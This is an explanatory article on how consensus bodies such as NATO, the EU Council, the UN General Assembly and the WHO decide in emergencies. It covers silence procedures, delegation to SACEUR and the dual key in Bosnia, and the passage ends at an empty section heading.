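# Emergency decision procedures in consensus institutions and their track record

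## How consensus bodies decide, and what an emergency procedure changes

Many international organisations act only when all, or nearly all, of their member states agree. NATO, a military alliance of 32 countries, makes all its decisions this way. The European Union (EU), with 27 members, does so in foreign policy and a few other fields. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, usually does so too, although its rules allow votes. Reaching agreement takes time, which is short during wars, bank runs and epidemics. Members have therefore created emergency procedures, which are rules or practices that let a body decide faster, or with the consent of fewer members, than its ordinary procedure allows.

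Consensus means that a body decides without a vote, provided no member formally objects. Unanimity means a vote in which no member votes against. A qualified majority is a voting threshold above half.

The difference between consensus and unanimity matters most to a reluctant government, because consensus lets it allow a decision to pass without voting for it. In 1999, when NATO was preparing to bomb Serbia over its conduct in Kosovo, every ally knew that Greece was uncomfortable with the plan. According to the US Congressional Research Service report *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2004), NATO asked governments only to object if they opposed the war, not to vote for it, and Greece chose not to object.

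### The ordinary rules

NATO does not vote and has made all its decisions by consensus since 1949, according to its own account (2023). This applies at every level, from the subordinate committees to the North Atlantic Council, the highest decision-making body, in which every ally sits. The rule is a custom that the founding treaty does not mention directly, as the NATO Defense College noted in *New Research Division Publication* (2016). The treaty requires unanimous agreement only when the allies invite a new state to join. Because each committee needs consensus, a government usually gets more than one chance to shape a text. Before NATO sent peacekeepers to Bosnia in the 1990s, a working group of colonels met for eight months to settle who would deploy what, and its draft then went through two higher bodies.

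The EU Council, where ministers of the member states meet, uses different voting rules for different subjects. It passes about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?* A qualified majority is at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the long-term budget and the harmonisation of indirect taxes need unanimity.

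According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a blocking minority must include at least four member states, so three large countries cannot block a law by themselves even if they hold more than 35% of the EU's population. The required majority rises to 72% of member states when a proposal does not come from the European Commission, the EU's executive, or the High Representative, its foreign policy chief. An abstention counts as a vote against under qualified majority voting but does not block a decision that requires unanimity.

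Written rules are only a rough guide to what ministers do. According to CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, unanimity was the Council's standard practice from 1966 to 1985, even where the treaties did not require it. The practice followed the Luxembourg Compromise, a political understanding that ended a French boycott of Council meetings in January 1966. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day* (2018) found that ministers seldom vote against a text or abstain, but that the possibility of a vote drives the bargaining. Negotiators want to know whether a blocking minority exists. If none does, the country chairing the meeting can threaten a vote, and governments that expect to lose tend to settle.

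The UN Security Council formally decides by vote rather than by consensus. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the rest are elected. Under the Charter article reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, a decision on substance needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member, so up to six elected members can vote no without blocking it. For the permanent members, the arrangement resembles NATO's, since each can block a decision or let it pass by abstaining. In 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504, on aid deliveries into Syria, with one permanent member in favour and four abstaining. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, the companion site to a handbook on the Council, records this rare result.

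The veto does not apply to procedural votes, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* points out, though members have at times disagreed about which votes are procedural. A permanent member's vote against a draft is also not always a veto. In December 2014 the United States and Australia voted against a draft and five other members abstained. The draft received eight votes in favour, one fewer than it needed, so *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* does not count the American vote as a veto.

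At the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's members, each country has one vote. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the World Health Assembly*, important questions such as new treaties need two thirds of the members present and voting, and most others need a simple majority. Members who abstain are not counted. Members prefer not to vote. Under the special procedures for a virtual session in the WHO's *WHA74(5)*, they were to take all decisions by consensus "as far as possible".

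The Pandemic Agreement of 2025, a treaty on preparing for and responding to pandemics, went through both a vote and a consensus decision in two days. Slovakia called for the vote in committee, according to Devex's *Landmark pandemic treaty adopted despite pushback by some countries*. The committee voted 124 in favour and none against, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted the text by consensus the next day, 20 May, as IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* reported. Slovakia could force a vote at the WHO but could not block the text alone, as it could have at NATO.

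### What one holdout can do

A holdout is a member whose objection blocks a decision that the others want, and adding members to a consensus body adds potential holdouts. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of objecting to a given proposal, independently of the rest. A body of 27 would then reach agreement about 58% of the time, and a body of 32 about 52%. Under the EU's qualified majority rule, at least four members would have to object to block a proposal, and four or more would object to only about two proposals in a thousand. Real governments watch and press one another, so the true odds differ.

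A holdout's simplest tactic is to wait. Hungary blocked €6.6 billion from the European Peace Facility, a fund that compensates member states for weapons they give to Ukraine, for more than two years, according to Radio Svoboda's *ЄС може розблокувати 6,6 млрд євро для України*. Budapest lifted its block only in June 2026, after Viktor Orbán's premiership had ended (Zavadska, *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid*, 2026). EU officials still had to prepare the legal framework, and the member states agreed to release the money nearly four months later, on 25 September, going by the date of Euronews' *EU countries agree to release long-stalled €6.6 billion in Ukraine aid* (2026).

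A holdout can also demand a concession in return for its consent, even one unrelated to the decision. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) reports that Orbán blocked a €90 billion loan for Ukraine over an unrelated dispute about a pipeline. A holdout can instead dilute the text. The Congressional Research Service observed that arguments over wording at NATO sometimes make a decision clearer and sometimes make it deliberately vague, so that a government can interpret it differently for its own public.

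The problem extends beyond one politician. By September 2026, EUalive was reporting that Slovenia's new prime minister, Janez Janša, had blocked a joint EU condemnation of Israeli settlement plans. In November, several prime ministers wanted to stay out of a €45 billion loan for Ukraine, according to The Irish Times' *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe’s Ukraine funding headache remains* (2026). Opting out is milder than a veto because it can let the others go ahead, though with fewer countries sharing the cost.

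### Why states accept slow rules

Governments keep consensus rules mainly because they do not want others to commit them to things they oppose. *To Protect the Pledge*, an article on NATO's consensus rule, says the option of a veto lets each ally protect its national sovereignty. This reason is strongest in defence. After the Iraq crisis of 2003, some US officials suggested that NATO adopt weighted voting like the EU's. Critics replied that a formula suited to less serious matters was wrong for an alliance that decides about the survival of countries and the lives of soldiers.

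Institutions also seek consensus because it encourages compliance. NATO has few forces of its own and the WHO cannot compel a country to follow its advice, so both rely on members to carry out what they have agreed. A government that consented has less excuse to hold back. For example, after attempts at consensus on the WHO's 2025 climate and health plan failed, the Assembly passed it by 109 votes to none with 19 abstentions, and Germany and the United Kingdom then dissociated themselves from one of its central principles, according to Ramakrishnan (2025), in *WHO*. This is only weak evidence that consensus improves compliance, because governments sometimes attach reservations to consensus texts too.

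Small countries see unanimity as a potential lifeline, according to Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* (2026), and a population threshold does little to reassure them. Eleven EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, nevertheless wrote to the High Representative in September 2026 to demand an end to "obstructive" vetoes in foreign policy, as Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) first reported. They wrote that if the culture of consensus prevents common action, "we will have legitimacy but no strength", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. But abolishing the foreign-policy veto would itself require unanimity. The Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel* criticised NATO on similar grounds and called for majority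 voting so that no single ally could paralyse the alliance in Russia's interest.

Defenders of consensus can fairly argue that disagreement, rather than the rule itself, slows decisions. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) explains that all the allies keep permanent delegations at the alliance's headquarters and often know one another's positions in advance, so they can meet and agree at short notice. The same page reports that in 1954 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, accepted a resolution on fuller consultation, with the reservation that acting mattered more than talking when a crisis broke without warning.

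### Six ways to decide faster

Emergency procedures change what counts as consent, how many members must give it, or when they give it. Consensus institutions have tried six main kinds of emergency procedure.

- Silence counted as consent. An official circulates a text with a deadline, and the text takes effect unless a member objects in time. NATO can use this silence procedure for any decision that needs consensus.
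- Advance delegation. Before a crisis, members authorise an official to take defined first steps without a new decision from them. At NATO that official is the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who commands the alliance's military operations.
- An expert-advised alarm. One official consults a panel of specialists and then declares an emergency. The head of the WHO does this when declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).
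- A lower voting threshold. Article 122 of one of the EU's treaties lets the Council adopt economic emergency measures by qualified majority, without a vote of the European Parliament.
- A new or different body. Members take a blocked decision to a forum where the holdout has no seat or no veto, or they create one, as the euro countries did with their rescue funds.
- Automatic effect. Members agree beforehand that a consequence will follow unless they vote to stop it. Under a snapback rule, suspended sanctions return unless the deciding body votes to keep them suspended.

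These procedures address different causes of delay. A silence procedure saves meetings and lets a hesitant government avoid taking a public stand, but it leaves every veto in place and so does little against a determined holdout. A lower voting threshold removes the single-member veto, and a change of forum can do the same. Advance delegation and automatic effect allow members to have the argument earlier, at a calmer time, when they may not yet know whom the decision will hurt. Snapback goes further by reversing the effect of the veto. In the Security Council, a permanent member that wants sanctions restored can veto the resolution that would keep them suspended. Unlike the other procedures, an alarm changes who may declare that an emergency exists, and it often leaves the response to governments.

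Most of these procedures need a trigger, an event or finding that allows their use. Whoever judges whether the trigger has occurred holds much of the power. Some measures also have a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless members renew them. A government that lost its veto in the emergency may regain it at renewal.

### How to tell whether a fast decision was legitimate

Legitimacy is acceptance that a body had the right to decide. Political scientists commonly divide it into input, throughput and output legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy in his work on democracy and the EU, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput, the process between them.

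Input legitimacy depends on whether the members bound by a decision, and elected parliaments, had a say in it. Good signs that it is lacking are bypassed members vetoing something else, dissociating themselves from the result or refusing to take part. Process legitimacy depends on how the body decided, including whether it followed its own rules and gave reasons that outsiders could check. Court rulings are the clearest sign of it, since judges can uphold or annul a measure. Output legitimacy depends on what the decision achieved. Its signs are whether governments comply, whether the public trusts the institution, and whether members renew or repeal the measure after the crisis.

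Any of these signs can be misleading, so a judgement is safer when several support it. Governments comply because of pressure as well as conviction, and they sometimes renew a measure because nobody wants to reopen the argument. Courts rule on legality, which is narrower than acceptance. Public trust also depends on the economy and many other factors.

The kinds of legitimacy can also conflict, as they did over Kosovo. The allies first sought UN backing, but gave up on a resolution when Russia signalled a veto. After debating whether to go to war without one, they concluded that the consent of all nineteen governments then in NATO gave the war some political legitimacy. The case was strong on input, at least among the allies, but open to attack on process because the Security Council had not authorised the war. Output suffered because the search for agreement delayed military action for several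 days while civilians were dying in Kosovo. Officials who took part, and were therefore judging their own decision, told the Congressional Research Service that the need for consensus had outweighed the need for speed.

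## Treating silence as consent

Of the six emergency procedures, silence changes the ordinary rules least, because every member keeps its veto.

Leo Michel, in *NATO Decisionmaking*, sets out the steps at NATO.

1. The Secretary General, who chairs the North Atlantic Council, or the chair of a NATO committee circulates a draft. The idea may come from the Secretary General, NATO's staff or an ally, and officials have usually sounded out governments beforehand.
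2. The same chair sets the deadline. Chairs often turn to silence when ambassadors cannot give their governments' positions by the end of a meeting and need instructions from home.
3. An ally that objects must notify NATO's staff in writing before the deadline. Diplomats call this breaking silence.
4. If nobody objects, the text counts as approved. If anyone does, the chair normally sends it back to the committee for more work.

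The Secretary General cannot overrule an objection. Michel warns that an official who appears to try may provoke further objections from allies who want to protect their own future vetoes. NATO does not normally name the governments that break silence, though their names sometimes leak, occasionally from the objecting government itself.

### Why a reluctant government stays silent

Greece did not object to the Kosovo war in 1999, although polls showed that about 95% of the Greek public opposed NATO intervention. It kept silent on the key decisions and stayed out of the combat operations. Michel argues that if ambassadors had been obliged to raise their hands, domestic pressure would probably have forced the Greek government to vote no, and one or two other hesitant allies might have followed. Nobody can test this claim, but the Greek government had an obvious reason to prefer silence to a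 show of hands.

Once the bombing had started, the Council's ambassadors normally reached decisions within 48 hours even under the rule, and they frequently bypassed their subordinate committees.

The Congressional Research Service notes that silence also spares a government from confronting its allies in person and from press reports that it is out of step with them. *To Protect the Pledge* adds that the same discretion helps governments hide side deals. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether a silent government agreed, gave in or received something in return. This weakens the process, even when every government has been heard. In the Greek case, the government's silence also did not reflect public opinion, since it acquiesced in a war that nearly all its voters opposed.

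### The Article 5 decision of 2001

Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all. The allies first invoked it on 12 September 2001, the day after the terrorist attacks on the United States. They agreed in a meeting, without a silence deadline, but the decision still depended, as in a silence procedure, on a text prepared in advance and the absence of any objection strong enough to stop it.

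Edgar Buckley, then the NATO official who ran defence planning and operations, later described how his staff wrote the text. On the afternoon of the attacks, NATO evacuated most of its headquarters amid reports of unidentified aircraft heading for Brussels. Buckley heard the Canadian ambassador remind his American colleague that the alliance had Article 5. No government had asked for a draft or sent instructions, and as far as Buckley knew, NATO had no clear policy on using its forces against terrorism. But NATO staff, unlike those at many international organisations, are responsible for drafting, so he and two colleagues began work that evening.

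Buckley and his colleagues first had to decide whether the September 11 attacks were an "armed" attack, since one colleague had asked whether an aircraft was a weapon. They concluded that the hijackers had used the planes as missiles. They also needed to distinguish the attacks from those of groups such as the IRA and ETA, which the allies did not regard as a matter for the treaty, so they chose two criteria, the attack's scale and its direction from abroad. Nobody had yet established who was behind it, so they made the commitment conditional: "If it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad". Buckley also had a colleague search the documents of NATO's 1999 Washington summit for statements on terrorism, because governments more readily accept language they have already agreed.

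Buckley gave the draft to the Secretary General, Lord Robertson, at about 7:30 the next morning. Robertson had it sent straight to the American authorities, and President George W. Bush had signalled his support by the time the Council met. Almost all the ambassadors were ready to approve it, but a small group wanted legal assurances that each ally would still decide for itself what action was necessary, and that NATO would not launch a collective operation without further consultation and another Council decision. Robertson adjourned the meeting while NATO's legal adviser wrote a memorandum that satisfied them. The Council then approved the statement with no significant change to the wording and issued it that evening, less than 16 hours after the draft had left Buckley's office.

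As those assurances show, the allies had declared their solidarity but had not decided to use force, and no government had committed itself to sending troops. The alliance lifted the "if" clause on 2 October, and two days later the Council agreed to eight measures that the United States had requested, including five radar surveillance aircraft to help defend American airspace. Michel considers the September decision a powerful political statement but judges that its immediate operational effect was negligible. Late in 2001 one ally other than the United States used the consensus rule to stop NATO's military staff from even planning support for humanitarian relief in Afghanistan.

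Critics told Buckley that the allies had been unwise to commit to a course that they never fully carried out and that the United States turned out not to want. Two weeks after the decision, the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, had told the Council that the mission should determine the coalition, meaning that Washington would choose its partners for each task. Buckley thought this approach was a fundamental misjudgement and shared the frustration of those who wanted NATO to do more, but he defended the decision itself. He replied that the allies did everything the United States asked and were ready to do more, and that NATO could not have taken on its later role in Afghanistan without that early show of unity.

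Buckley was defending his own draft, and his claim about Afghanistan is hard to check. Michel's explanation for NATO's limited role is more persuasive because it does not depend on whether the September decision was wise. The United States had its own right of self-defence, wanted to keep the support of Muslim countries, and knew that most allies could not deploy much force so far from home.

### The General Assembly without a vote

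The UN General Assembly normally adopts resolutions by majority vote or by consensus. In March 2020 the pandemic stopped it from meeting. Decision 74/544, *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020), let the Assembly's president circulate drafts for at least 72 hours, after which a draft was adopted if none of the 193 members had objected. The arrangement was to last until the end of May, but members extended it three times, using the same silence procedure, until the end of August.

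A state could object by emailing a letter to the president, who then informed the other states. The president could send the draft back to its sponsors or to a mediator, and a revised version could go through another round of at least 72 hours. According to the UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), a vote was not technically possible.

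The procedure therefore turned a majority body into a consensus body in which any of 193 members could block a draft. If each had a 2% chance of objecting, as in the earlier example, only about one draft in fifty would pass. *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions adopted* (UN General Assembly, 2020) nevertheless lists 37 resolutions and 34 decisions that the Assembly adopted by silence. Most were routine. Members passed 21 of the resolutions on 30 June alone, all on budgets and finance, mainly for peacekeeping. Many of the decisions postponed meetings or filled committee seats.

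Political texts were harder to pass. Russia proposed a declaration of solidarity on the pandemic that also opposed trade wars and any sanctions without Security Council approval. It failed on 2 April after the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Ukraine objected, according to the Associated Press' *UN rejects 2 COVID-19 resolutions from Russia, Saudi Arabia*. A few days before the second deadline, the Associated Press (2020) reported that Russia was trying again with about 30 co-sponsors and had dropped the passages on trade wars and Security Council approval. The new draft still welcomed a statement by developing countries that criticised sanctions, and it failed on 22 April. That day, objections from Syria and Iran also defeated a Saudi draft that welcomed the economic promises of the G20, a group of large economies.

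Some disputes were only about wording. The Assembly had planned to adopt a declaration on 24 June for the UN's 75th anniversary. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, the United Kingdom broke silence on behalf of six countries over the phrase "shared vision for a common future". One state also had a concern about a sentence on climate change. In a letter (UN General Assembly, 2020), the Assembly's president proposed new wording for that sentence and set a new deadline of 6 July. IISD reported that members had reached consensus by 7 July, about two weeks late and after the anniversary.

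In June the president also proposed a procedure for remote voting, which would have removed the new veto. The proposal itself had to pass by silence, and on 19 June the president, Muhammad-Bande (2020), told members that the silence had been broken.

The argument intensified in November, when delegates could again meet in person. Liechtenstein's ambassador complained of "paralysis and deadlock" during the lockdown and pointed out that the Assembly's main resolution on the pandemic had to wait until delegates could meet again. The UN General Assembly's *25th plenary meeting* (2020) records the ambassador's argument that no state has a reason to compromise if every state can block any decision. This fits the Jacques Delors Institute's finding that the mere possibility of a vote pushes ministers in the EU Council to settle. Costa Rica's delegate objected that the silence procedure gave every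 state a "de facto veto", even against an overwhelming majority.

India defended the silence procedure the next day. Its delegate called it a great leveller that gave large and small countries equal power, and said that "a veto for all is a veto for none" (UN General Assembly, *26th plenary meeting*, 2020). India also credited the lockdown arrangements with more than 70 resolutions, which is about right if decisions are included. But most of those texts faced little opposition, whereas states that objected to the Russian and Saudi drafts were able to block them.

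Cuba, China and several other countries criticized electronic voting, the proposed alternative. They feared cyberattacks and said that small missions lacked the staff and equipment to take part on equal terms. Cuba added that any change in how the Assembly applied its rules should require consensus. Russia also opposed the voting plan, even though two of its drafts had failed under the silence procedure. The United States and the United Kingdom supported the plan, even though they had helped to defeat those drafts under the existing procedure.

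The Assembly adopted the plan on 13 November by 123 votes to 19, with 29 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *For Exceptional Circumstances, General Assembly Adopts Special Decision-Making Procedure*. The plan applies only when safety risks prevent the Assembly from meeting in person for a prolonged period. The president decides whether this condition is met after consulting the chairs of the main committees and others. Drafts still go through 72 hours of silence, but an objection now leads to a remote vote instead of defeat, according to an earlier United Nations summary of the plan. Uncontroversial texts can therefore still pass by silence, but a single member can no longer veto a draft. Russia's representative appealed to members never to use the procedure.

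### The EU's written vote

The EU Council also has a silence procedure, but its *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009) reserves it for four narrow purposes: replying to questions from members of the European Parliament, appointing members of two advisory committees, deciding to consult other institutions, and implementing foreign policy through COREU, a secure message network. The country chairing the Council sets the deadline according to urgency. Outside foreign policy, it is normally three working days.

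For other urgent decisions, the Council uses the ordinary written procedure, in which governments vote in writing instead of at a meeting. The voting thresholds set by the treaties still apply, so one objecting government can block a decision that requires unanimity. The Council later used a written vote to keep Russian central bank assets frozen.

Before the pandemic, a single government could also block a written vote, because ambassadors had to agree unanimously to hold one. The Council changed this through a written procedure that ran from 20 to 23 March 2020. Ambassadors could then choose a written vote by whatever majority the decision itself required. All the member states agreed to the change, but Hungary and Poland attached a statement insisting that it was temporary and must not become a precedent. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2020) reproduces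 their statement.

The Council extended the temporary rule twelve times, until 30 June 2022, and made it permanent the following month. *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2022) justified the permanent rule by citing the experience of the pandemic and recent international events that had required urgent action. It also specified that ambassadors should use the procedure only in urgent cases and after thorough preparation, so that governments could coordinate at home and national parliaments could be involved. These reasons and limits count in favour of the process. However, two governments had accepted the temporary rule on the express condition that it would end.

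### Which objections silence can overcome

A silence procedure puts the most pressure on a government that objects mildly and alone. The Congressional Research Service reasons that such a government may stay silent because it does not want to be the only one to send a formal letter of objection. The pressure is weaker when several governments object together, as three did in 2003 over planning for Turkey's defence.

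Silence procedures are also more likely to succeed when members give up little by consenting. In April 2020, just after suspending its funding of the WHO, the United States did not block a Mexican resolution in the General Assembly on access to medicines that acknowledged the WHO's "crucial leading role". General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, so letting it pass committed the United States to little.

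A discreet procedure can help governments that object as much as those that acquiesce. The UN uses a similar no-objection rule to decide which non-governmental organisations may attend some of its meetings. A 2025 UN report on an Assembly debate recorded criticism that governments could use the rule to block organisations silently, often without giving a reason.

A shorter deadline does not stop determined holdouts. It would not have saved Russia's second draft, because several governments opposed what remained of Russia's position on sanctions and trade, and they could object with a single email.

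## Authorising an official to act first

Advance delegation lets governments give their consent before a crisis, whereas a silence procedure still requires them to consider each new text after the crisis has begun. The head of the WHO has delegated power to declare international health emergencies, and the European Central Bank has much wider delegated powers.

Members have to settle beforehand what triggers the power, which steps the official may take, how soon the official must report, and when the decision returns to the members. For instance, an air commander might be allowed to intercept any aircraft that enters allied airspace without clearance, but have to report the interception at once and get a political decision before pursuing the aircraft across the border. If members leave any of these points vague, they will probably have to argue about it during the crisis.

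### NATO's six phases

Without delegation, a NATO operation goes through a long process, which NATO divides into six phases.

- Phase 1, warning: NATO's intelligence system, an ally or a partner reports a possible crisis. The Council can drop the matter, have it watched more closely, consider diplomatic and precautionary steps, or order a full assessment.
- Phases 2 and 3, assessment and options: Committees advise on what the crisis means for the allies' security, while SACEUR develops a response strategy. The Council may then choose an option and issue an Initiating Directive, which starts formal planning.
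- Phase 4, planning: SACEUR writes a concept of operations and then a detailed operation plan. Both go to the Military Committee, which represents the national chiefs of defence, and then to the Council for approval.
- Phase 5, execution: The Council issues an Execution Directive, and forces deploy. It normally reviews the mission twice a year.
- Phase 6, transition: NATO hands over to other authorities and withdraws.

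The Council decides by consensus about five times before any soldiers deploy. The planning phases can overlap, and the allies can move through them quickly if they agree. But they can also halt the planning at any step, according to the NATO Legal Gazette's *NATO Legal Cornerstones* (2014).

### What SACEUR may do without asking

SACEUR is traditionally an American general who also commands US forces in Europe. The US president appoints him, the US Senate confirms him and the Council approves him, as NATO's *Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR)* (2025) explains. From the start, in 1950, the allies wanted a commander with "sufficient delegated authority" to turn national units into an integrated force in peacetime as well as in war, according to NATO.

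His most immediate power is over air defence, which operates around the clock in peacetime under his command. He also has a classified list of measures that the allies have approved in advance as part of the NATO Crisis Response System. NATO introduced this system in 2005 but first used it in a real crisis in 2014, after Russia intervened in Ukraine.

László Keszely, a colonel in Hungary's defence ministry, reports in *Experiences in the Application of NCRS Compatible National Crisis Response Measures' System* (2015) that SACEUR could have ordered many of the measures NATO then considered alone, but he asked for the Council's position or approval every time. The Military Committee forwarded only a few of the proposals, and the Council accepted all of those. NATO was trying not to provoke Russia, and a commander who acted alone on such a sensitive matter would have risked a quarrel with the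 governments he depended on.

The governments then had to put the measures into effect at home. Romania took two days, most countries took a week to ten days, and a few took more than two weeks. Hungary had written its own version of each measure in advance, so officials needed only ten minutes to match NATO's first list to the national one. Only one measure on that list required a cabinet decision, but Hungary sent the whole list to the cabinet anyway. Keszely thought the slower procedure had been useful because it gave governments time to make well-founded decisions. It also meant that delegating authority saved much less time than it could have.

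NATO defence ministers widened SACEUR's powers in June 2015. The Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, told reporters that they had authorised SACEUR to "alert, stage and prepare" troops so that they would be ready to leave once the Council had made the political decision. When a journalist asked whether follow-on deployments in a fast-moving crisis would need the Council's approval or could be left to the military commander, Stoltenberg did not answer directly.

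The change allowed NATO's spearhead force to prepare while ambassadors were still talking, which might have saved a couple of days, according to an article republished by the Atlantic Council. The force normally needed about five days to respond, or 48 hours if already on higher alert. The analyst Jonathan Eyal objected that the new powers would be meaningless unless the political decision also came faster. In Stars and Stripes' *Politics of deployment pose challenge for NATO's new spearhead force*, he argued that SACEUR should be able to decide on rapid deployments within NATO territory, because allies might not agree in time on how to respond to disguised aggression, such as soldiers without insignia. The Atlantic Council's *NATO Needs an Emergency Council for Timely Crisis Management* proposed giving that decision to a smaller emergency council. NATO adopted neither idea in 2015, and the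 full North Atlantic Council still had to decide on deployment.

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the NATO allies activated defence plans drawn up after 2014. Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said the plans gave commanders "some more authority within politically defined guidelines" (SpaceWar, *NATO activating defence plans for allies as Russia invades Ukraine*). The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) then asked governments to give him command of NATO's four battlegroups in Poland and the Baltic states. They agreed, which let him move those troops within conditions set by the Council (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *SACEUR to assume command of eFPs*, 2022). French troops of the NATO Response Force began arriving in Romania on 28 February. NATO (2022) called this the force's first activation for collective defence.

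Those four days followed months of visible Russian preparations, during which the allies had time to consult. SACEUR also still sought the Council's permission, although the 2015 decision already let him alert troops. According to openparliament.ca, a Canadian general told parliamentarians that SACEUR had asked the Council to put high-readiness forces on standby.

In June 2022 NATO's leaders instructed SACEUR to prepare plans for defending each region of the alliance, and they approved the plans in 2023. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) Christopher G. Cavoli* (2024), General Cavoli said the last comparable plan dated from 1989. The allies now keep more forces at standing readiness for known tasks, which leaves less to settle after an attack. The plans are secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which steps SACEUR may take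 once they are active. Governments are still involved in activating them. The military representatives of all 32 allies took part in a 2025 exercise to rehearse activation, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2025).

| Step | Who decides | New Council decision needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept intruders in allied airspace | SACEUR's air command and the country concerned | No |
| Alert, stage and prepare NATO's response forces | SACEUR, since 2015 | No, though he has sometimes asked |
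| Activate a defence plan | The Council | Yes |
| Move forces under an active plan | SACEUR, once governments have transferred them | No, within the Council's conditions |
| Launch a new operation | The Council | Yes |

### Drones over Poland

Poland recorded about 19 incursions by Russian drones on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, during a large Russian air attack on Ukraine. Polish forces, with allied support, shot down several of the drones, according to DefenseScoop's *Russian drone incursions prompt NATO to initiate new military activity* (2025). The allied planes that responded included Dutch F-35 fighters and an Italian surveillance aircraft, according to *NATO launches "Eastern Sentry" to bolster posture along eastern flank* (2025). The allies did not have to convene the Council first, because they had agreed long before that their air defences should respond to intruders.

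Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which gives any ally that feels threatened the right to a discussion. The Council held one on 10 September, according to NATO (2025). Poland could get the meeting without anyone's consent, but a joint decision there would have needed consensus.

On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a reinforcement of air defences from the Arctic to the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. General Alexus Grynkewich, the current SACEUR, said the order had gone out as the press conference began and that he had the authority to launch the operation himself. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *NATO announces the establishment of the mission "Eastern Sentry"* linked the launch to the Council's discussion two days earlier, so Grynkewich at least knew what governments thought. He also depended on them for equipment. France offered three fighter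 jets, and Denmark offered two jets and a frigate.

The order came less than three days after the incursion. The allies would have needed a new consensus to declare the incursion an armed attack under Article 5 or to launch an operation beyond their own territory. Eastern Sentry outlasted the incursion that prompted it, and Grynkewich still listed it among NATO's current activities in January 2026 (NATO, 2026).

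### Two keys in Bosnia

NATO's worst experience with delegated power came during the war in Bosnia in the 1990s, when its commanders could not act without the UN's consent. The UN had peacekeepers on the ground, with NATO aircraft overhead. In June 1993 the Security Council allowed states, in close coordination with the UN Secretary-General, to use air power in support of the peacekeepers around six "safe areas", towns it had declared off limits to attack. NATO's Council agreed that August that the Secretary-General must authorise the first use of air power. Officials called the arrangement the dual key, because both organisations had to consent before a plane could attack.

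Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali held the UN's authority to approve air attacks. In early 1994 he let Yasushi Akashi, his civilian representative in the region, approve close air support, meaning attacks to protect peacekeepers under fire. A battalion's request had to pass through UN headquarters in Sarajevo and then Zagreb. When peacekeepers first asked for such support, in March 1994, approval took so long that the attack never took place.

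UN officials also had reason to hesitate, because their troops were lightly armed and scattered among the warring forces. In late May 1995, after NATO bombed ammunition depots near the Bosnian Serb headquarters at Pale, Bosnian Serb forces took several hundred peacekeepers hostage.

On 6 July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, a safe area that held tens of thousands of Bosniak civilians and a few hundred Dutch peacekeepers. The Dutch asked for air support repeatedly over the next few days, but their UN superiors refused or deferred the requests. On the evening of 10 July General Bernard Janvier, who commanded the UN forces in the former Yugoslavia, put off the decision again. The Dutch expected an air attack the next morning, but their superiors were still waiting for a proper request. NATO planes that had been in the air since early morning had to return to Italy to refuel. Janvier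 and Yasushi Akashi, the UN Secretary-General's special representative, gave their approval shortly after noon, and at about 2:40 p.m. two aircraft dropped two bombs.

The Bosnian Serbs threatened to kill the Dutch soldiers they had captured, and the Dutch government asked for the air attacks to stop. Srebrenica fell that day. Over the following days Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys, which international courts have ruled a genocide.

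Faster approval might not have saved Srebrenica, because a few air attacks could have failed to stop the advance and the hostages would still have been in danger. But the UN's own inquiry, which Boutros-Ghali's successor, Kofi Annan, published in 1999, criticised the organisation for treating air power as a last resort. Under the dual key, that reluctance was decisive because one unwilling UN official could stop an attack that NATO was ready to carry out.

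Ministers and commanders from sixteen countries met in London on 21 July. They warned that an attack on Goražde, another safe area, would bring a substantial air response, and NATO soon extended the threat to the remaining safe areas. Boutros-Ghali transferred the UN key for air strikes from Akashi to Janvier. An American admiral, Leighton Smith, held NATO's key. Both organisations still had to consent, but the two key holders were now military commanders, and governments had told them in advance what should trigger an attack.

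On 28 August a mortar attack on a market in Sarajevo killed dozens of people. Janvier was away, so General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia, gave the UN's approval for air strikes the same day. The last British peacekeepers were leaving Goražde, where they could have become hostages. NATO began bombing early on 30 August and flew about 3,500 sorties before the campaign ended in September. The parties agreed on peace terms in November at Dayton, Ohio.

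Transferring the key was only one reason for this outcome. Croatian and Bosnian government forces were advancing on the ground, American diplomats were pressing for a settlement, and fewer peacekeepers were at risk of capture. The earlier consent was also open to dispute. Russia had voted for the 1993 resolution on air power but condemned the bombing campaign that NATO based on it.

### The UN's Emergency Platform

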